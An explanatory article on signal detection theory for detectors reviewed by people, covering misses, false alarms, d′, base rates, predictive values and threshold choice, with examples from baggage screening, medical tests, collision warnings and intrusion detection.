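# Designing human-machine systems around detectors that miss targets and raise false alarms

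## Why can no detector avoid both misses and false alarms?

A detector is a device or program that examines a series of cases and issues an alert, a message that a target may be present, whenever the evidence in a case looks strong enough. Hospital monitors look for failing hearts and lungs, intrusion detectors for attackers on a computer network, air traffic conflict alerts for aircraft on converging paths, and some classifiers for misbehaviour by AI agents. Usually a person receives the alert and decides how to respond. All these systems miss some targets and raise some false alarms, reporting targets that are not there. Engineers can make both errors rarer, but they cannot eliminate both at once as long as the evidence is ambiguous. Much of the design of such systems, including the work left to people, follows from this limit.

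An airport baggage scanner makes a convenient example. The scanner takes an X-ray image of each bag, software marks the images that may show a forbidden item, and a human screener clears the bag or sends it for a search by hand. Huang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Application of human-in-the-loop hybrid augmented intelligence approach in security inspection system*, ran a detection program over 33,819 images from the checkpoints of a hub airport, where more than 100 inspectors had already judged the same bags. A security expert then reviewed the images to settle which bags really held contraband, most of it power banks. Every bag falls into one of four outcomes:

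| | Machine issues an alert | Machine stays silent |
|---|---|---|
| Contraband in the bag (8,627 bags) | Hit: 8,288 | Miss: 339 |
| No contraband (25,192 bags) | False alarm: 4,952 | Correct rejection: 20,240 |

The hit rate is the share of targets that the detector flags, here 96.1%. The false-alarm rate is the share of target-free cases that it flags, here 19.7%. Writers use "false-alarm rate" inconsistently. Huang and colleagues give the machine's rate as 37.4% because they divide false alarms by the number of alerts, not the number of clean bags. When a detector monitors a continuous stream, such as a heartbeat or a strip of ground that may hold mines, there are no separate clean cases to count, so engineers often report false alarms per hour or per unit of area. *The Threat Detection System That Cried Wolf* (Cazares, 2017) distinguishes this measure from the probability of a false alarm.

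The 339 misses are exactly the bags that the machine cleared and an inspector caught. The expert's recount lists no bag that both wrongly cleared, which is hard to believe of so many bags, so the true hit rate is probably somewhat lower than these counts imply.

### Two distributions and a threshold

Signal detection theory explains both errors by reducing everything a detector measures about a case to one number, the strength of the evidence that a target is present. Swets, Dawes and Monahan (2000), in *Psychological Science Can Improve Diagnostic Decisions*, give the example of eye pressure as a sign of glaucoma. In their invented figures, healthy eyes have pressures from 0 to 40 and diseased eyes from 10 to 50. A reading of 5 must come from a healthy eye and a reading of 45 from a diseased one, but a reading between 10 and 40 could come from either. The doctor has to set a threshold, say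 30, and treat every eye at or above it as diseased. Diseased eyes below the threshold are misses, and healthy eyes at or above it are false alarms.

Suppose the doctor lowers the line to 10. The test then catches every diseased eye, but every healthy eye with a pressure of 10 or more is also diagnosed with glaucoma. If the line is just above 40, there are no false alarms, but most of the diseased eyes may go undiagnosed. A detector can eliminate misses by flagging everything, or false alarms by flagging nothing, but it can't eliminate both here because healthy and diseased eyes produce the same readings over part of the range.

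Real evidence seldom has such hard edges. The standard version of the theory assumes two bell-shaped normal distributions of equal width, one for cases without a target and one, further up the scale, for cases with a target. The distance between their means, counted in standard deviations, is the discriminability, written d′ and pronounced "d prime". Landy, in *Signal Detection Theory*, gives the formula that recovers it from a detector's record:

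d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false-alarm rate)

The function z converts a proportion into a number of standard deviations from the mean of a normal curve. For example, z(50%) is 0, z(84%) is about 1 and z(16%) is about −1. The hit rate gives the threshold's distance below the mean of the targets, and the false-alarm rate gives its distance above the mean of the non-targets. The sum of these distances is the gap between the two means.

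For the airport machine, the formula gives 1.76 + 0.85, or a d′ of about 2.6. The inspectors, taken as one group, flagged 90.3% of the contraband bags and 4.9% of the clean ones, which gives a d′ of about 3.0. The machine caught more contraband than the inspectors because its threshold was laxer, even though its evidence separated the bags less well. If the normal model holds, raising the machine's threshold until its false-alarm rate matched the inspectors' would reduce the share of contraband bags it caught to about 83%.

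The percentage of correct answers mixes up how well someone can tell targets from non-targets with how readily they report a target. Wixted (2026), in *Signal Detection Theory*, compares two hypothetical people taking a memory test with equal numbers of old and new faces. One correctly calls 84% of the old faces old and wrongly calls 16% of the new ones old; for the other, the figures are 98% and 50%. Both have a d′ of about 2, meaning they distinguish old faces from new ones about equally well, but the first is right 84% of the time and the second only 74%, because the second says "old" more readily.

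Plotting the hit rate against the false-alarm rate for every possible threshold gives a curve that bows towards the corner where the detector catches every target and raises no false alarms. Engineers call this the receiver operating characteristic, or ROC curve. A detector with a d′ of 0, which cannot tell targets from non-targets, gives a straight diagonal. According to Landy, discriminability determines the curve, and the threshold determines where on it the detector operates.

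The word "receiver" comes from radio engineering. In *The theory of signal detectability*, Peterson, Birdsall and Fox (1954) asked how an observer watching a fluctuating voltage should decide whether it contains a signal or only noise. The psychologist John Swets took the idea from wartime radar experts and applied it to human decisions, according to the Association for Psychological Science's *John Swets*. Wixted traces a separate origin within psychology to Gustav Fechner, who proposed in 1860 that the same weight feels slightly different each time a person lifts it because the nervous system is noisy. Fechner studied psychophysics, the measurement of how sensations depend on physical stimuli. David Green and Swets combined the two lines of work in their 1966 book *Signal Detection Theory and Psychophysics*.

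### What a higher hit rate costs

A detector with a d′ of 3, about as good as the airport inspectors, catches half the targets if its threshold sits at the mean of the target distribution. That threshold is 3 standard deviations above the mean of the non-targets, so only 0.135% of them exceed it, assuming a normal distribution. To catch 90% of the targets, the operator must lower the threshold by 1.28 standard deviations, to 1.72, and 4.3% of the non-targets then set off an alert. Catching 99% requires a threshold of 0.67, which a quarter of the non-targets exceed. The middle column below shows these false-alarm rates, and the columns on either side show those of a worse and a better detector.

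| Hit rate | False-alarm rate at d′ = 2 | at d′ = 3 | at d′ = 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 2.3% | 0.135% | 0.003% |
| 90% | 24% | 4.3% | 0.33% |
| 99% | 63% | 25% | 4.7% |

Out of 10,000 clean bags, the detector in the middle column would stop 13 or 14 at the first setting, 430 at the second and 2,500 at the third. Gaining the last nine points of hit rate multiplies the false alarms almost sixfold, because the threshold is then low enough to reach levels of evidence that are common among harmless cases. Most people would call this detector excellent. Given one random target and one random non-target, it finds stronger evidence in the target 98% of the time, which is the area under its ROC curve.

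Changing the threshold only moves an operator up or down a column, and moving to the right requires a different detector. For example, raising the share of targets detected from 90% to 99% while keeping the false-alarm rate at 4.3% requires a d′ slightly above 4.

Swets and colleagues give a medical example with a weaker detector. A radiologist who acts whenever the probability of breast cancer exceeds 5% might find 80 of every 100 cancers and wrongly alarm 20 of every 100 healthy women. Lowering the threshold to 2% raises those figures to 95 and 50. The evidence in the images is the same at both thresholds, and d′ stays between 1.6 and 1.7. Which threshold is better depends on how serious each kind of error is.

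Better evidence can come from a sharper sensor, more measurements, or a better way of combining the measurements already at hand. For combining them, Swets and colleagues favour statistical rules that weight each item by how well it predicted known outcomes in the past. O'Brien and Feldman explain in *Signal Detection Theory and Methods for Evaluating Human Performance in Decision Tasks* that when several independent sources of equal quality are combined perfectly, d′ grows with the square root of their number. Four gauges with a d′ of 0.65 each therefore reach only 1.3 together. Two cameras filming through the same fog are not independent, so combining them raises d′ by less than this rule predicts.

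The trade-off exists whether or not the distributions are normal, because lowering a threshold can only add alerts, and where the distributions overlap, the added alerts include both targets and non-targets. The exact error rates, however, depend on the assumption of normal curves. Landy describes cases in which target evidence varies more than non-target evidence, which makes the ROC curve asymmetric. A figure such as 0.135% comes from the far tail of an assumed distribution, where small departures from the normal shape make a large difference. Designers should therefore measure false-alarm rates that low rather than calculate them from d′.

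### Why the overlap persists

Some of the overlap is measurement noise. Landy notes that the evidence varies even when the situation stays the same, partly because of conditions in the world, such as fog or dim light, and partly because of the observer's nervous system. In an X-ray image, the objects in a bag lie on top of one another, so a crowded suitcase is harder to read than a single laptop in a tray. Better instruments reduce this kind of overlap but rarely eliminate it.

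Even perfect instruments would leave some misses and false alarms. O'Brien and Feldman give the example of height: a person can be measured at exactly 5 feet 6 inches and still be either a man or a woman. They make the same point about a cooling system whose temperature readings overlap between normal running and malfunction. The problem is acute in forecasting because the target event has not happened yet. Two aircraft on converging paths may collide, or one of the pilots may turn in the next few seconds, and the radar tracks at the moment of the alert are consistent with both outcomes. Swets and colleagues list similar questions, such as whether a psychiatric patient will commit violence or a storm will strike.

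Some opponents also try to make the overlap larger. Huegli, Merks and Schwaninger (2022) note in *Benefits of Decision Support Systems in Relation to Task Difficulty* that trained screeners usually recognise a home-made bomb by its parts, such as the detonator, the power source and the wires. A bomb-maker can hide those parts among the ordinary components of a laptop or a kettle. In the theory's terms, this shifts the targets towards the harmless cases, so a d′ measured on earlier targets overstates how well the detector will perform against new ones. Even without an opponent, a single d′ averages over many kinds of target. The program that Huang and colleagues tested was weaker than the inspectors on rare items such as knives, tools and mercury, so its hit rate of 96.1% largely reflects its performance on power banks.

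A vague definition of the target adds overlap that no sensor can remove. Swets and colleagues' list of questions includes whether an applicant is legally disabled. Two competent assessors can read the same file and disagree, and a detector that matches one of them errs by the other's standard, so some of its errors are disagreements about what the target is. At the airport, one expert decided which bags counted as contraband, and another might have classified some of them differently.

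People often use "false alarm" to describe nuisance alerts as well. A nuisance alert comes from an accurate reading and follows the detector's rule, but nobody needs to act on it. For example, a heart monitor set to alert whenever the pulse drops below 50 will do so for an endurance athlete whose pulse is 45 during sleep. If an electrode slips off and the monitor reports a stopped heart, that is a false alarm. A better electrode would help prevent the false alarm, but preventing the nuisance alert requires a different limit or a rule that accounts for the patient's normal pulse. A count that combines the two gives an engineer little idea of which repair to make.

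### The person at the other end

Hit rates and false-alarm rates describe a detector's performance to someone who knows which cases contain targets. An operator knows only whether the detector gave an alert, so the relevant figures are the positive predictive value (PPV), the share of alerts that are true, and the negative predictive value (NPV), the share of silent cases that contain no target. Cazares calls the first pair the developer's view and the second the operator's view. At the airport, the machine's PPV was 62.6% and its NPV was 98.4%. Where targets are much rarer than power banks, PPV can be very low even when d′ is high.

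Wiczorek and Meyer (2016), in *Asymmetric effects of false positive and false negative indications*, use compliance for the tendency to act on an alert as if the problem were real, and reliance for the tendency to take no action while the system is silent. Both are sensible with a perfect detector, but with a real one, compliance is mistaken when the alarm is false and reliance is dangerous when the detector misses a problem, unless the person can check the alert or the silence against the underlying data.

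But cross-checking is also detection. A screener looking at an X-ray image has a d′ and a threshold, sees evidence from bombs that overlaps with evidence from harmless items, and makes both kinds of error. Huegli and colleagues tested 98 certified airport screeners on simulated images. About two thirds of the screeners used an explosives detector with a 75% hit rate and a 9% false-alarm rate. When the electronic device containing the bomb lay in a separate tray, these screeners cleared 42% of the bombs the detector had flagged and 60% of those it had missed. When the device was inside a packed bag, the figures rose to 54% and 82%. In both arrangements, screener and detector together stopped fewer bombs than the detector's alerts alone would have. The targets were unusually hard, and bombs appeared in about 4% of the images, far more often than in real luggage.

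## How likely is an alert to be real when targets are rare?

In Huang and colleagues' airport test, about a quarter of the bags held contraband, and 62.6% of the machine's alerts were true. Most detectors look for something far rarer. If the earlier detector with a d′ of 3 screens 100,000 cases, of which 100 contain a target, the base rate (the share of cases that contain a target) is 0.1%. At the threshold that catches 90% of the targets, the detector flags 90 of the 100 targets and 4.3% of the other 99,900 cases, which is about 4,280 false alarms. Only 90 of the roughly 4,370 alerts are true, so the PPV is 2%.

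| Hit rate | True alerts | False alarms | PPV | Misses | NPV |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50 | 135 | 27% | 50 | 99.95% |
| 90% | 90 | 4,280 | 2% | 10 | 99.99% |
| 99% | 99 | 25,000 | 0.4% | 1 | 99.999% |

The strictest of these thresholds gives more false alarms than true alerts and misses half the targets. At the most lenient threshold, about one alert in 250 is true.

An alert with a PPV of 2% is still useful because it raises the chance of a target from 1 in 1,000 to about 1 in 49. A team that searched only the flagged cases would open 4.4% of the total and could find up to 90% of the targets, but it would find nothing in 98 out of 100 searches.

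### The formula behind the counts

The same counting works for any detector. Write b for the base rate, H for the hit rate and F for the false-alarm rate. Among N cases there are bN targets, and the detector flags HbN of them. The remaining (1 − b)N cases contain no target, and the detector flags F(1 − b)N of those. Dividing the true alerts by all the alerts removes N:

PPV = Hb / [Hb + F(1 − b)]

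This is Bayes' rule, which converts the probability of an alert given a target into the probability of a target given an alert. The same steps, applied to the silent cases, give the other predictive value:

NPV = (1 − F)(1 − b) / [(1 − F)(1 − b) + (1 − H)b]

The role of the base rate is easier to see in odds, the ratio of true alerts to false ones:

true alerts : false alarms = b/(1 − b) × H/F

The first factor is the odds before any alert, which depend on how rare targets are. In the example, they are 1 to 999. The second factor is a multiplier that depends on the detector. At a 90% hit rate, an alert is 21 times as common among targets as among non-targets, so it raises the odds to 21 to 999, or about 1 to 48. The multiplier is 370 at the strictest threshold and 4 at the laxest.

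A designer can also turn the formula round and ask how low the false-alarm rate must be for a wanted PPV:

F = H × b/(1 − b) × (1 − PPV)/PPV

For a detector that catches 90% of the targets, the highest permissible false-alarm rates are as follows.

| Base rate | For a PPV of 10% | For a PPV of 50% | For a PPV of 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 1 in 12 | 1 in 110 | 1 in 990 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 120 | 1 in 1,100 | 1 in 10,000 |
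| 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 1,200 | 1 in 11,000 | 1 in 100,000 |

When targets become ten times rarer, the false-alarm rate has to fall roughly tenfold to keep the PPV the same. At a base rate of 1 in 1,000, a PPV of 50% requires a d′ of about 4.4 under the normal model, and a PPV of 90% requires about 5. Few detectors of ambiguous evidence are that good, and it takes a lot of testing to prove that one is. If the false-alarm rate is 1 in 10,000, a tester needs about 100,000 cases without a target to observe even ten false alarms.

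### Collision warnings and intrusion detectors

Getty, Swets and colleagues (1995) observed that even very sensitive detectors with very strict thresholds often have a low PPV, because dangerous conditions are so uncommon. Parasuraman, Hancock and Olofinboba (1997) applied the argument to cars in *Alarm Effectiveness in Driver-centered Collision-Warning Systems*. They accepted that a warning system could combine a high hit rate with a low false-alarm rate, since engineers by then had cheap radars, low-noise sensors and good algorithms for particular types of crash. Even so, they showed that only a small proportion of the warnings would precede a real collision.

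Smith and Zhang (2004), in *SAfety VEhicles using adaptive Interface Technology (Task 9)*, cite an estimate that a given driver on American roads has a rear-end collision about once in 25 years. They report that the first 15 drivers in a field test of a forward-collision warning received about 1.5 alerts an hour. At that rate, someone who drives for an hour a day would hear nearly 14,000 alerts for each collision. An industry guideline they quote recommends less than one nuisance alert a week, but even one a week would add up to 1,300 for each collision.

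These ratios depend on what counts as a target. If the system is meant to warn of near misses as well as collisions, more of its alerts are true. Smith and Zhang include near misses and still expect unneeded alerts to outnumber appropriate ones by several orders of magnitude.

Axelsson (2000), in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*, worked out the same problem for computer security. He imagined a site with a few tens of workstations, a couple of dozen users and one security officer, who probably had other duties. The computers wrote 1,000,000 audit records a day, each a log entry of something a user or program did. Two intrusions occurred each day and each affected 10 records, so the base rate was 20 in a million.

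If the detector flags every record of an intrusion and only 1 in 100,000 of the others, the PPV is about 66%. With a more realistic hit rate of 70%, it is 58%. If the false-alarm rate rises to 1 in 1,000, the PPV drops to about 2%, even for a detector that never misses. To estimate the officer's workload, Axelsson groups the records into 100,000 events of ten records each. The lower false-alarm rate then produces about one false alarm a day, and the higher rate about 100. An officer might be able to investigate 100 alerts, but Axelsson doubts that anyone would keep caring about them when only two were real.

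The hit rate makes so little difference because it cannot exceed 100%. Raising it from 70% to 100% multiplies the ratio of true to false alerts by 1.4, whereas cutting the false-alarm rate from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 100,000 multiplies it by 100. Axelsson therefore concludes that the ability to suppress false alarms limits an intrusion detector more than the ability to recognise intrusions does.

He then compared his requirement, a 70% hit rate with 1 false alarm per 100,000 events, with three published evaluations. Several detectors had false-alarm rates between ten and a thousand times too high. At his hypothetical site, somewhere between one in ten and one in a thousand of their alerts would be real. A few of the best detectors came close to the requirement, but one of these was tested on simulated network traffic, in an evaluation where hit rates fell sharply when the testers introduced unfamiliar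 attacks.

Axelsson acknowledges that his base rate was a guess, and his choice of what to count as one case was also a guess. Suppose a detector judged each user's whole day instead of ten records at a time. With two dozen users and two intrusions through different accounts, the base rate would be about 8%. The detector would probably also have a higher false-alarm rate per case, since a whole day gives harmless behaviour more chances to look odd. A false-alarm rate of 1 in 1,000 would mean 100 false alarms a day if a case is ten records, but one every few weeks if a case is a user's whole day.

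### One detector, many predictive values

A detector's data sheet can list its hit rate and false-alarm rate but not its PPV, the share of alerts that are real, because that also depends on how common targets are where the detector is used. *Clinical expertise and cognitive reflection predict fewer misconceptions in Bayesian diagnostic reasoning* (Hefter, Hinkel and Hinkel, 2026) repeats an example that Germany's public health institute gave for rapid coronavirus tests. The test catches 80% of infections and wrongly flags 2% of uninfected people. If 5 in 10,000 people are infected, 2% of positive results are correct, compared with 81.6% if 1,000 in 10,000 are infected.

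The airport machine's PPV would change as much. If only 1 bag in 1,000 held contraband, and the machine's hit rate and false-alarm rate stayed the same, its PPV would fall from 62.6% to about 0.5%. Those two rates may change too. A different airport has different luggage, and a different hospital has patients at different stages of disease, so moving a detector can change its hit rate, its false-alarm rate and the share of cases that are targets all at once.

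Developers often test detectors on sets with far more targets than the detector will meet in use, because a realistic set would contain too few targets to measure the hit rate. The PPV in such a test is higher than it will be in use. Cazares advises managers to estimate the real base rate early, from historical records or intelligence, while they can still change how people will use the system. In her hypothetical example, a cargo scanner with a 90% hit rate and a 5% false-alarm rate screens 10,100 items, 100 of which are threats, and its PPV is 15%. In a 1997 review of how people use and neglect automation, Parasuraman and Riley blamed many false alarms on designers who ignored the base rate when they balanced false alarms against misses.

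A low base rate has the opposite effect on NPV, making it high even for a useless detector. In the 100,000 cases, the setting that misses half the targets has an NPV of 99.95%. A detector that never issues an alert would have an NPV of 99.9%, because 99,900 of the cases contain no target. At Axelsson's site, the same detector would have an NPV of 99.998% while missing every intrusion.

NPV is informative only in comparison with the base rate. When 1 case in 1,000 contains a target and the detector's hit rate is 50%, about 1 in 2,000 unflagged cases contains a target, which is half the base rate. At a 90% hit rate, the figure is about 1 in 9,600. A manager who knows that 99.95% of the unflagged cases were harmless can't tell from that figure alone whether the detector is any good.

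### How people misread the figures

Some specialists, including Huang and colleagues, use "false-alarm rate" for the share of alerts that are false. Axelsson also does this when he writes of a 50% false alarm rate among 100 alarms, though he defines the term correctly elsewhere in the same article. The two quantities are far apart when targets are rare. In the 100,000 cases, at a 90% hit rate, the false-alarm rate is 4.3%, while 98% of alerts are false.

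"Accuracy" can also mislead, because writers use the word for two different measures. Axelsson describes a medical test that is 99% accurate in the sense that it gives the right result for 99% of sick people and 99% of healthy people. If 1 person in 10,000 has the disease, only about 1% of those who test positive are sick. Other writers use accuracy to mean the share of all cases that a detector gets right. When targets are rare, this measure can favor a detector that never issues an alert. The box that never does so is right in 99.9% of the 100,000 cases, while the detector with a d′ of 3 is right in 95.7% at a 90% hit rate and 99.8% at a 50% hit rate.

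Psychologists distinguish two errors in estimates of PPV, although the same wrong answer can reflect both. The inverse fallacy is mistaking the hit rate for the PPV. For example, one blood test for prostate cancer is positive in about 86% of men who have the disease, and a patient may conclude that a positive result means an 86% chance of cancer. Base-rate neglect is giving too little or no weight to the rarity of the condition.

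Medical training offers limited protection against either. Hefter and colleagues gave eight diagnostic problems to 30 physicians and 56 students of psychology and medicine, stating the prevalence and the test's error rates as percentages. Depending on the problem, between 65% and 93% of the participants answered wrongly. When the researchers weighted each answer by how certain the participant felt, wrong answers outweighed right ones on average, so many participants were not simply guessing. The physicians did not do significantly better than the students, though the 19 specialists and senior physicians did better than the 11 residents. The study was small, and where participants had to supply their own figure, it counted as correct only if it matched the result of Bayes' rule apart from rounding. Some of the wrong answers may have been close enough for practical purposes.

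The best-known remedy is to replace percentages with natural frequencies, which are counts of cases from one imagined population. In percentages, 0.1% of cases contain a target, and the detector flags 90% of targets and 4.3% of the other cases. In natural frequencies, 100 of 100,000 cases contain a target, and the detector flags 90 of them and 4,280 of the other 99,900. These counts already reflect the base rate, so the reader only needs to compare the 90 real alerts with the total of 4,370 alerts.

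McDowell and Jacobs (2016), in *When, Why, and for Whom Are Natural Frequency Formats Most Effective?*, pooled twenty years of research on natural frequencies. Fenwick, Campitelli and Thompson (2026), in *Explaining success in Bayesian reasoning with the adaptive toolbox and expertise*, report that replacing probabilities with natural frequencies raises correct answers from about 4% to about 24%, which still leaves about three quarters of people wrong. Some psychologists think this format helps because human minds evolved to handle counts, while others think counts simply make it clear which group is part of which. Fenwick and colleagues note that training and diagrams also help, and that some mathematically trained people solve the problems in any format.

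Natural frequencies also work poorly when one test follows another. Schulz, Wegwarth and Giese (2025), in *Risk expression using likelihood ratios and natural frequencies in Bayesian inference tasks*, had 329 students solve problems in both natural frequencies and odds. For a single positive test, 36.2% found the PPV with natural frequencies and 21.6% with odds. For two positive tests in a row, 4.9% found it with natural frequencies and 10.6% with odds. If the two tests err independently, a student using odds just multiplies by the same number again, while a student using counts must first turn them back into rates. The most common mistake in the single-test problem with natural frequencies was to give the hit rate as the PPV, so the format does not eliminate the inverse fallacy.

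All these studies asked people to calculate. A designer who knows the base rate can do the calculation for them and state the result, such as "2 of every 100 alerts are real". Du, Huang and Yang (2019), in *Not all information is equal*, tested different ways of describing a detector on 60 people. Participants steered a simulated swarm of drones while an imperfect detector searched the drones' photographs for a person, and they could leave the steering display to check the photographs themselves. The researchers told some participants the detector's PPV and NPV, some its hit rate and the share of empty scenes it correctly identified as empty, and others only its overall percentage of correct answers.

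People who knew the predictive values trusted the weaker of two detectors without checking 84% of the time when it was silent, compared with 38% for people who knew the hit rate. The NPV was 92%, so most of the extra checking was wasted. People who knew the predictive values also earned higher total scores, by steering better rather than finding more targets. Those who knew only the overall percentage scored about as well. The comparison was somewhat unfair to the hit-rate group, because they needed the base rate to work out the predictive values and nobody told them what it was.

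Du and colleagues expect predictive values to help even more when targets are rarer than the 30% in their experiment. That seems likely for alerts, because the gap between hit rate and PPV widens, but doubtful when the detector is silent. An operator who is told that 99.95% of silent cases are safe will reasonably stop checking them, and may never learn that the detector misses half the targets.

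## Where should the threshold be set?

A detector whose alerts are 98% false may still have the right threshold if missing a target does enough harm. Signal detection theory gives an exact rule for weighing misses against false alarms. The rule depends on staff dealing properly with every alert, so it needs correcting when they are short of time or no longer trust the detector.

### The rule that minimises cost

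The rule uses two costs, each measured against the correct decision in the same situation. Suppose a factory fire does £20,000 of damage when the alarm catches it early and £100,000 when the alarm misses it. The miss costs £80,000, because the fire would have done £20,000 of damage even if the alarm had caught it. The cost of a false alarm is how much worse off people are than if the detector had stayed silent. *User Settings of Cue Thresholds for Binary Categorization Decisions* (Botzer, Meyer and colleagues, 2010) defines both costs this way.

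Call the costs M for a miss and A for a false alarm, and write b for the base rate, as before. Each case has a likelihood ratio, L, which is how many times more common its evidence is among targets than among non-targets. Putting L in place of H/F in the earlier odds formula gives the odds that this particular case contains a target:

odds of a target = b/(1 − b) × L

If the detector stays silent, the expected loss is the probability of a target times M. If it issues an alert, the expected loss is the probability of no target times A. The alert is the cheaper choice when the odds of a target are greater than A/M, so the detector should issue one when

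L > (1 − b)/b × A/M

The right-hand side is usually called β. The National Academies' *Appendix D* uses calculus to derive the same rule and equates β with the slope of the ROC curve at the best operating point. As an operator relaxes a strict threshold, each further rise in the false-alarm rate brings fewer extra hits than the last. The best threshold is where the benefit of the extra hits no longer exceeds the harm from the extra false alarms.

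In the running example, d′ is 3 and 100 of the 100,000 cases are targets. If a miss is 1,000 times as bad as a false alarm, β is 999 × 1/1,000, or almost exactly 1. The detector should therefore flag any case whose evidence is more typical of targets than of non-targets. Under the normal model, the best threshold is d′/2 + ln(β)/d′ standard deviations above the non-target mean, or about 1.5 standard deviations here. At that threshold, the hit rate is 93%, the false-alarm rate is 6.7% and the PPV is only 1.4%.

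The table compares this setting with others. Each false alarm adds 1 to the cost, and each miss adds 1,000. The last column gives the cost ratio, M/A, at which each setting would be best.

| Hit rate | Misses | False alarms | Total cost | Cost ratio for which this setting is best |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50 | 135 | 50,100 | 11 |
| 65% | 35.3 | 435 | 35,700 | 34 |
| 90% | 10 | 4,280 | 14,300 | 520 |
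| 93% | 6.7 | 6,670 | 13,400 | 1,000 |
| 99% | 1 | 25,000 | 26,000 | 12,000 |

At the threshold that minimizes expected loss, the detector raises about 70 false alarms for every true alert, but each true alert prevents as much loss as 1,000 false alarms cause. A low positive predictive value (PPV) therefore doesn't prove that a threshold is wrong.

The cost ratio doesn't have to be exact either. If a miss really costs 2,000 times as much as a false alarm, or only 500 times as much, a threshold chosen for a ratio of 1,000 raises the total cost about 8% above the minimum. But if the ratio is really 10,000, the same threshold roughly doubles the total.

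Base rates can matter more than the consequences of errors. Swets and colleagues describe HIV tests whose manufacturers had chosen thresholds for screening donated blood. Clinics later used the same thresholds to diagnose people, although a false alarm now meant further tests for a healthy person instead of a discarded pint of blood. The estimated infection rate ranged from 30 per 100,000 among low-risk donors to 45,000 per 100,000 among visitors to methadone clinics. With the consequences of errors held constant, a positive result should have required a likelihood ratio of about 3,000 for the donors and close to 1 for the methadone clinic visitors.

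An opponent can also learn a fixed threshold and exploit it. *Enhancing Aviation Security Through the Use of Signal Detection Theory* (Scurich, John and Burns, 2022) examines how the US Transportation Security Administration chooses airline passengers for quicker, lighter screening. The agency gives passengers whose scores suggest a lower risk a higher chance of selection, rather than applying a strict cut-off, so an attacker can't count on any score to get the lighter screening. However, chance sends some passengers to the wrong queue, and these errors would bring no benefit if attackers never adapted.

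### When staff cannot examine every alert

The lowest-cost setting in the table produces about 6,770 alerts. If staff have time for only 500 and take them in order of arrival, they will reach about 7 of the 100 targets. They would reach far more if the threshold were raised until the detector issued only 500 alerts. The hit rate would fall to about 65%, but staff could examine every alert and so reach about 65 targets, and the PPV would rise to 13%. Ranking the original alerts by strength of evidence and examining the 500 strongest would have the same effect.

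Limiting the alerts to 500 amounts to treating a miss as 34 times as costly as a false alarm, although in the example it is 1,000 times as costly. A manager can use this difference to decide whether to hire more reviewers. Just below the raised threshold, about 1 case in 35 contains a target, so examining 35 more cases would prevent one miss and cause 34 false alarms. If the cost of a false alarm already includes the reviewer's time, the extra reviewers would save many times what they cost.

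Alerts also arrive unevenly. A threshold that fills the staff's time on an average day will overload them on a busy one, so the practical limit is somewhat below 500.

### The person as part of the system

These calculations assume that reviewers recognise every target they examine. *Systems with Human Monitors* (Sorkin and Woods, 1985) drops that assumption and models the machine and its operator as two noisy channels with partly correlated noise. Sorkin and Woods had factories, flight decks and power-plant control rooms in mind.

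Designers usually choose the threshold that gives the machine the best balance of hits and false alarms. Sorkin and Woods showed that this setting is not the best for the machine and operator together, because their joint performance depends heavily on how the threshold interacts with the operator's monitoring strategy. They concluded that designers could gain a great deal by accounting for the operator's workload. In *Dual-Task Performance Consequences of Imperfect Alerting Associated With a Cockpit Display*, Wickens and Colcombe (2007) write that the analysis also implies that the pair may outperform an unaided operator only when the detector's false-alarm rate is fairly low.

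Lowering a detector's threshold makes it flag more targets, but the whole system can catch fewer if reviewers act on a smaller share of the true alerts. Suppose that at the lower of two thresholds, reviewers receive 6,770 alerts, nearly all of them false, and act on half of the true ones. The detector flags 93% of the targets, but the system catches only 47%. Suppose that at the higher threshold, reviewers receive 500 alerts and act on 90% of the true ones. The detector flags only 65% of the targets, but the system catches 58%. The lower threshold would catch more targets than the higher one only if reviewers acted on over 62% of its true alerts. The 50% and 90% response rates are assumptions, and a designer would have to measure the real rates at each threshold.

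Taking the person into account can also justify a lower threshold. If a reviewer can dismiss a false alarm at a glance, it takes up a few seconds instead of causing an evacuation, so β falls. But if operators watch the raw data closely enough to find many targets unaided, a miss by the detector does less harm, so β rises.

The best threshold may differ between users. *Improving Human Decisions by Adjusting the Alerting Thresholds for Computer Alerting Tools* (Gadala, Strigini and Ayton, 2021) gives the example of a collision warning for drivers. Novices overlook more dangers than experts do, which suggests giving them a lower threshold, but they may also brake suddenly at false alarms that experts would ignore, which suggests a higher one. Designers would have to run a test to find out which effect is larger.

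The same researchers asked 47 people to correct spelling mistakes with two versions of a simulated spell-checker. Both versions made the same total number of errors, but one flagged more words. On easy passages, the better editors left 30% fewer errors with the version that flagged more words, while the weaker editors did better with the other version. On difficult passages, the weaker editors did better with the version that flagged more words, and the better editors did about equally well with both.

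The evidence is weaker than the 30% suggests. The researchers ran eight tests of whether the better threshold depended on ability alone, and only one was significant. They also ran four tests of whether it depended on ability and difficulty together, and three were significant.

Operators can also change how many targets there are to detect. Meyer and Bitan (2002), in *Why better operators receive worse warnings*, point out that a skilled operator prevents many of the events that should trigger a warning, which lowers the base rate and therefore the PPV. Suppose two plant operators have identical detectors with a 93% hit rate and a 6.7% false-alarm rate. One lets faults develop in 1% of the periods that the detector checks, and the other in 0.1%. The PPV is 12% for the first operator and 1.4% for the second. Meyer and Bitan also demonstrated the effect in an experiment with a simulated process-control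 task.

A manager who compared the two detectors by PPV might send the careful operator's detector for repair. Similarly, a fall in PPV after a training course may mean that the training worked. The detector should still be given a stricter threshold after the training, because β rises about tenfold when the base rate falls from 1% to 0.1%.

### Setting the threshold low to be safe

Designers tend to set thresholds low regardless of the operator's workload. Clark and Bustamante (2008) call this the fail-safe approach in *Enhancing Decision Making by Implementing Likelihood Alarm Technology in Integrated Displays*. Designers let the alarm respond to a wide range of conditions, many of them harmless, so that it reports most real problems. Clark and Bustamante also mention legal concerns among the reasons designers install alarms.

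Device makers have good reason to prefer false alarms to misses. A miss can lead to an injury and an investigation, with a log showing that the device gave no alarm. False alarms mostly waste the time of nurses, pilots and guards, whom the maker does not pay. If one of them ignores a true alarm, the log shows that the device worked, and the blame shifts to the operator. The problem grows when several makers' devices share a room, because one nurse hears all the alarms, even if each maker chose a defensible threshold for its own product.

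The fail-safe approach can be right even when self-interest motivates it. A person can check an alert and discover that it is false, but nothing prompts a check after a miss. When misses are very harmful, setting the threshold too low can also do less harm than setting it too high. In the table, the setting that catches 99% of the targets costs less than the one that catches 65%, despite its 25,000 false alarms. Wickens and Colcombe concluded from experiments with student pilots that designers were justified in accepting more false alarms to avoid misses, even though the pilots complied less with the alerts.

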